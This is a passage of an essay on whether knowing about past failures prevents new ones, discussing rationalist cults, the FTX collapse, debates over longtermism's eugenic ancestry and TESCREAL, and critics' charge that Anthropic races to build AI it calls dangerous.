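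Many academics who study such groups treat the beliefs as secondary and blame isolation, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees, however, insisted that beliefs were the core problem in their groups. In Brennan's account, the Zizians held an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to make choices, under which a person should always escalate when threatened. They had argued for it seriously for years before the violence. Brennan warns that their own account of the group's inner workings is speculative, because there are no former members to ask.

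Leverage Research began with a grand theory of psychology and long sessions in which members analysed one another's beliefs. Some researchers started using "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people. Over time many took the occult more literally, and the organisation split into factions that fought each other with rituals. Its research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the saner groups couldn't act as a check on the rest.

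Brennan's most useful question was what daily life had been like. People from the groups that went wrong remembered ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signaled betrayal, while people from Benton House, an early rationalist house that was also demanding, remembered learning to drive and getting a first programming job. Within Leverage, too, the groups with a goal in the outside world did better than those that spent their days working on one another's minds.

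This pattern fits the rule Alexander took from *Seeing Like a State*, to be wary when rationalists branch out into self-help. Leverage was founded in 2011, so it had already been working on self-help for several years when he wrote. Alexander had the right lesson, but a loose community cannot make its members follow it, and the people most drawn to a theory for fixing their minds may be the least inclined to listen.

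Brennan traces some of the danger to things rationalists value. They admire people who take ideas seriously by acting on whatever an argument implies, and people with "agency", who will break the usual rules to reach a goal. Both traits are risky in someone whose argument is wrong. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups, said that rationalists do outsource their thinking to others, "but not to the typical authorities". This is a better version of the old charge that rationalists despise experts. Brennan also blames a belief in enormous stakes, such as human extinction from AI, which can make any personal sacrifice look small. Poverty, mental illness and having nowhere else to live made it harder for members to leave.

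Alexander had expected the community's mistakes to be new ones, and he was partly right. No earlier group had gone wrong through this particular decision theory, but groups had long gone wrong when their members stopped checking their beliefs with outsiders and their cause seemed to override ordinary morality. Brennan suggests that rationalists talk more about "ethical injunctions", rules against acts such as murder that one should follow however good the argument for breaking them. Yudkowsky had already written about ethical injunctions in 2008.

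### FTX

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 tests whether writing down a warning helps, although it involved effective altruists more than rationalists and Alexander could fairly say that it wasn't his group. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the exchange, had taken up effective altruism and meant to give most of his fortune to its causes. He used customers' deposits to prop up his trading firm, Alameda Research, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year after the bankruptcy.

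William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, had encouraged Sam Bankman-Fried years earlier to earn money in order to give it away, and had been an unpaid adviser to FTX's charitable fund. Days after FTX collapsed, MacAskill wrote that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means. He listed places where people in the movement had said so, including sections of his own *What We Owe the Future*, a passage from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, the guiding principles of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and an essay by Holden Karnofsky on the dangers of trying to maximise anything.

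So the movement knew about this kind of failure. MacAskill concluded that if Bankman-Fried had misused the money, he had not listened to the warnings. That may be true, but it means the warnings didn't restrain the person who most needed them. MacAskill also admitted he had known that people worried about the misuse of effective altruist ideas, and had thought the danger worth taking seriously but "speculative and unlikely". He and others had stated the principle clearly, but had been much less ready to suspect that one of their own biggest donors might break it.

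It isn't clear that the principle failed in Bankman-Fried's case. He may have reasoned that the good he would do justified the risk to his customers, or he may have panicked over his trading firm's losses, as financiers with no interest in philanthropy have done. The movement's own mistake was to depend on him and vouch for him, and it had specific warnings about him as well as generic ones. The specific warnings included the contest entry of August 2022 and the experience of people who had worked with him. In a comment under MacAskill's statement, the husband of Alameda co-founder Tara Mac Aulay wrote that she and many others had parted from Bankman-Fried in early 2018, at least partly over his business ethics.

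Other commenters thought it unfair to expect charities to see what professional investors had missed, when the investors stood to lose a fortune. One replied that MacAskill and the fund's board knew more than investors did about Bankman-Fried's character and about relations among the people around him. Both points seem right, but charities were trusting rich donors too much long before cryptocurrency. Essays on the ethics of means and ends don't replace the usual remedies, which are routine steps such as talking to a donor's former partners and not relying on a single fortune.

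### The missing comparison

These cases show that knowing about a failure doesn't reliably prevent it, but they can't show that knowing makes no difference. Brennan looked mainly for groups that had gone wrong, and nobody has counted the rationalist houses, companies and reading groups that went well. Half a dozen bad groups would be alarming out of 60 but might be better than average out of 600. Failures that people avoided are even harder to count, because if someone dropped a plan for a strict commune after reading about cults, there is no retrospective to study.

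There is no rate for anyone else either. Even Mowshowitz, who gave a number for every outcome for Dragon Army, admitted he didn't know how often ordinary group houses end in disaster. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", since a murder with a philosophical justification gets more attention than one without. Kaj Sotala had earlier made a similar point in a comment on Alexander's essay, writing that any large enough community will eventually have some terrible episodes. To learn more, a researcher would have to compare rationalist groups with other groups of young people who live and work together for a cause, and then see whether those whose founders had studied past failures did any better.

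## How the phrase is used in arguments about longtermism and AI safety

Without such a comparison, people still argue about the skulls case by case, and they use the phrase for different purposes. Some use it as a defence, to say they know how earlier attempts went wrong. Others use it as a demand, as Duncan Sabien's readers did in 2017 when they kept asking whether he had noticed the skulls. People can also use it to mock those who noticed the skulls, said so and failed anyway.

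Dated examples of the mockery are hard to find. In the 2025 article on rationalist cults, Brennan uses the mocking tone but not the phrase, writing that one would expect readers of Yudkowsky's essays to be paragons of critical thinking, or at least not to "wind up summoning demons".

### Manheim's defence of longtermism

David Manheim used the phrase to defend longtermism in a 2021 post called "Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition". Writers in Current Affairs and the Los Angeles Review of Books had recently attacked longtermism, arguing in part that the project of saving humanity from extinction has racist and eugenic precedents. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century also claimed to be safeguarding the species, by trying to control who had children.

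Manheim called the historical connection "indisputable". He thought people should worry when a largely white, Western, educated and male group discusses how to fix everything. He also found longtermists' neglect of the roots of their ideas worrying, but suspected many critics would have been even more alarmed if longtermists had written about those roots and tried to excuse them.

Manheim then quoted Alexander's request that critics do a quick search before accusing anyone. He argued that these critics had looked at where longtermism came from and ignored what longtermists do, why they do it and how often they admit uncertainty. Longtermists, he wrote, were still motivated partly by Peter Singer's practical ethics and the practice of pledging money to charity. He called it "farcical" to equate eugenics with transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance human abilities.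 He gave more weight to the worry that some routes to a safer world would make inequality worse.

"Yes, we see the skulls," he wrote, and he admitted that some longtermist proposals had "glaring drawbacks". He was humbler than Alexander, but he named no proposal that longtermists dropped or changed because of this history. He also wrote that nobody could accuse longtermism of "insufficient attention to risk", which conflates two kinds of risk. Longtermists pay close attention to the risk of human extinction, but a person can study that for years without asking whether the remedy will hurt anyone.

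### The exchange in the comments

John Halstead didn't find the charge of racism compelling. He argued that preventing extinction is very good for non-white people, because extinction would be terrible for a great many of them, both those alive now and those who might live later. Another commenter imagined a rich and nearly all white group of survivors rebuilding the species from bunkers. Halstead objected that this was hypothetical. He wrote that a critic who makes a charge as serious as racism should show that something longtermists have actually done was bad for some group, and he couldn't think of an example.

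Manheim answered that longtermists had so far done little except theorise, so most of the possible harms had to be hypothetical. But he gave one actual harm, which was that many effective altruists who used to work on global health and poverty, or donate to it, had moved to other causes. He didn't disagree with their choice, but he thought it counted as a harm to the global poor. Another commenter pointed out that the Current Affairs article had made much the same complaint, and that effective altruists can move a lot of philanthropic money.

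Halstead replied that almost nobody works only for the global poor, so if neglecting them is racist, then nearly everyone is racist. He also denied that the shift did net harm, because he counted future people. The other side responded that helping one person doesn't cancel an injury to another, and that if the world keeps getting richer, hardly any of the future people saved will be poor by today's standards. Neither side gave a figure for how much money had moved or what it would have achieved.

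By then the argument had moved from eugenics to whether someone who might be born in 300 years has the same claim to help as a child with malaria today. People could disagree about that even if longtermism had a spotless past. Manheim thought a small group should be slow to dismiss what most people believe on such a question. Halstead answered that in 1500 most people would have accepted slavery. His example supports his case less than it seems to, because the enslaved would have sided with the reformer, while people who lose a health programme may well object.

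A different commenter objected to the whole idea of noticing, arguing that affluent white Westerners can't remove racism from their own institutions by reflecting on themselves, because they will miss things that people from elsewhere would spot. Another suggested that much of the resistance to longtermism comes from people who suspect its supporters have little qualification to decide for everyone else, and mentioned charities that now give the people affected a say in their grants. Alexander had drawn a similar lesson from *Seeing Like a State*, in which planners failed because they ignored what residents knew. Longtermists can consult the living people who would bear the burdens of their decisions, even though they can't consult people who don't exist yet.

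Another comment raised a concern besides eugenics, applying Alexander's "creepy skull pyramid" to longtermists who propose harming people alive today to protect a hypothetical future. Its mildest example was slowing down AI, which might also slow economic growth and therefore the fall in global poverty. Its extreme examples came from the Current Affairs article, which said the philosopher Nick Bostrom believes pre-emptive violence and global surveillance should remain options.

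The commenter didn't think only longtermists faced such trade-offs. Strict export controls on pathogens make an attack less likely, but they make it harder for poor countries to develop their own biological manufacturing. Diplomats have long argued over the same conflict in the treaty against biological weapons, which commits states both to preventing the spread of such weapons and to sharing materials and knowledge. The commenter worried that longtermism makes people give more weight to preventing harm, and Manheim largely agreed. This worry is a better use of Alexander's image than his own list of failures, because it identifies a step in longtermist reasoning that could lead to the same result again.

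### When an idea's ancestry counts

Émile Torres, the philosopher who wrote the Current Affairs article, developed the historical charge with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru in a 2024 paper. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians want to settle space and create minds very different from ours, and singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.

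Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas grew out of Anglo-American eugenics and now motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence. They also claim that the old discriminatory attitudes survive among the people building it, that these people's systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that talk of "safety" helps companies escape accountability. They would prefer researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test. Their charge is stronger than the one Manheim answered, because it concerns what people believe and build now as well as whose ideas they inherited.

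In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan doubts that the label tells us much and treats the bundle as a loosely connected group of beliefs. If the connection is loose, evidence that eugenicists shaped one of the seven doesn't automatically count against the other six. A transhumanist may not care about charity, for example, and an effective altruist may not want to live for a thousand years.

Even a direct line of descent doesn't make an idea false. Karl Pearson, who held a chair of eugenics in London, developed the correlation coefficient, and statisticians still use it because they can check that it works without trusting him. Similarly, the danger from an asteroid doesn't depend on who first worried about asteroids.

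A movement's ancestry matters more when its members have kept the premise that led their predecessors astray. Eugenicists thought that the quality of future generations justified sterilising living people. Longtermists who rule out such sacrifices have dropped that premise, but any who would accept surveillance or violence for the sake of future people have kept part of it. Ancestry also matters more when an idea rests on judgement that is hard to test, such as an opinion about which people will contribute most to civilisation, because an old prejudice can survive there unnoticed. Ancestry therefore gives critics a reason to look for a surviving fault, but they still have to find it in what longtermists or AI developers think and do today, as Gebru and Torres say they have.

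### The charge against Anthropic

People who work on AI safety, the prevention of accidents and catastrophes from advanced AI, seem to have rarely used Alexander's phrase directly in 2025 and 2026. Critics make a similar argument in other words about the recent mistake that people who had warned AI could be dangerous went on to build it. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj wonders whether being right about AI led effective altruists to help create it.

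The usual example is Anthropic, which researchers founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, promising to put safety first. Its early investors included Sam Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funds AI safety work. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that people might be unable to control self-improving AI and that such AI could give a few people too much power, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using safety as a brand while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

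The signatories object to Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. They say its rivals are in the same race, and they don't claim that it is more dangerous than those rivals. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the signatories disagree about almost everything but are all wary of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The signatories made this point without Alexander's image of the skulls, but it concerns the kind of known failure he meant, and effective altruists had written about it before FTX collapsed.

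The list of names also makes it harder to say who "we" are in "we have noticed". Torres signed, as did Douglas Hofstadter, whose law Alexander had quoted, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares's institute and Anthropic have both warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they drew opposite conclusions about whether to build it. A critic who says that the movement knew and failed anyway is therefore blaming some people for what others did, though those who recommended jobs at Anthropic or invested in it bear more responsibility.

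Anthropic's own documents support much of the factual charge. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported that in June 2026 the company warned that AI might soon begin improving itself, and asked AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. In October it filed an S-1, the document a company gives American regulators before selling shares to the public. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company told investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played this danger down. On his reading, self-improving AI is the core of the business plan, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it, and the company won't slow down unless the rest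 of the industry does.

A researcher whose resignation Fortune (2026) reported in September came closest to Alexander's theme. He thought staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said staff at Anthropic understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He thought neither company was behaving responsibly. If he is right, Anthropic's staff are going faster because they have noticed the risks.

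Anthropic doesn't regard this as a contradiction. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, in which the company calls its position a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier than with only less careful ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also describes a "race to the top", in which a leading company can raise the standard for the whole industry by showing others how to build the technology responsibly.

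Amodei defended that strategy in October, a few weeks before the statement, in a long reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both men's examples. Calvin's included deals for $500 billion of computing power, a draft bill that would override significant parts of state AI law, and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei's included strict biological safeguards, a delay to the Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for SB 53, a Californian AI safety law. He said these had cost Anthropic a lot of money and outweighed Calvin's examples, some of which he admitted were mistakes. Both lists are specific enough to check. On regulation, for instance, Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, while Lansing points out that the company had publicly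 opposed an earlier, much stronger Californian bill.

The bet itself is harder to check. It combines a version of Alexander's second step, that people who understand a danger are less likely to cause it, with the claim that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Every developer can make that claim about the others, and it becomes truer with each new developer at the frontier. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. Alexander's hope of making "slightly fewer" horrendous mistakes is reasonable for a blog, but it is not very reassuring from a company that tells its investors it might endanger humanity.

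Probably the most damaging item is Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it set itself for handling more dangerous models. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Such a promise is useful mainly because it binds a company later, when stopping has become expensive and the arguments for going on look unusually good. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A company that stops alone may indeed hand the lead to someone less careful, but that was just as true when Anthropic made the promise.
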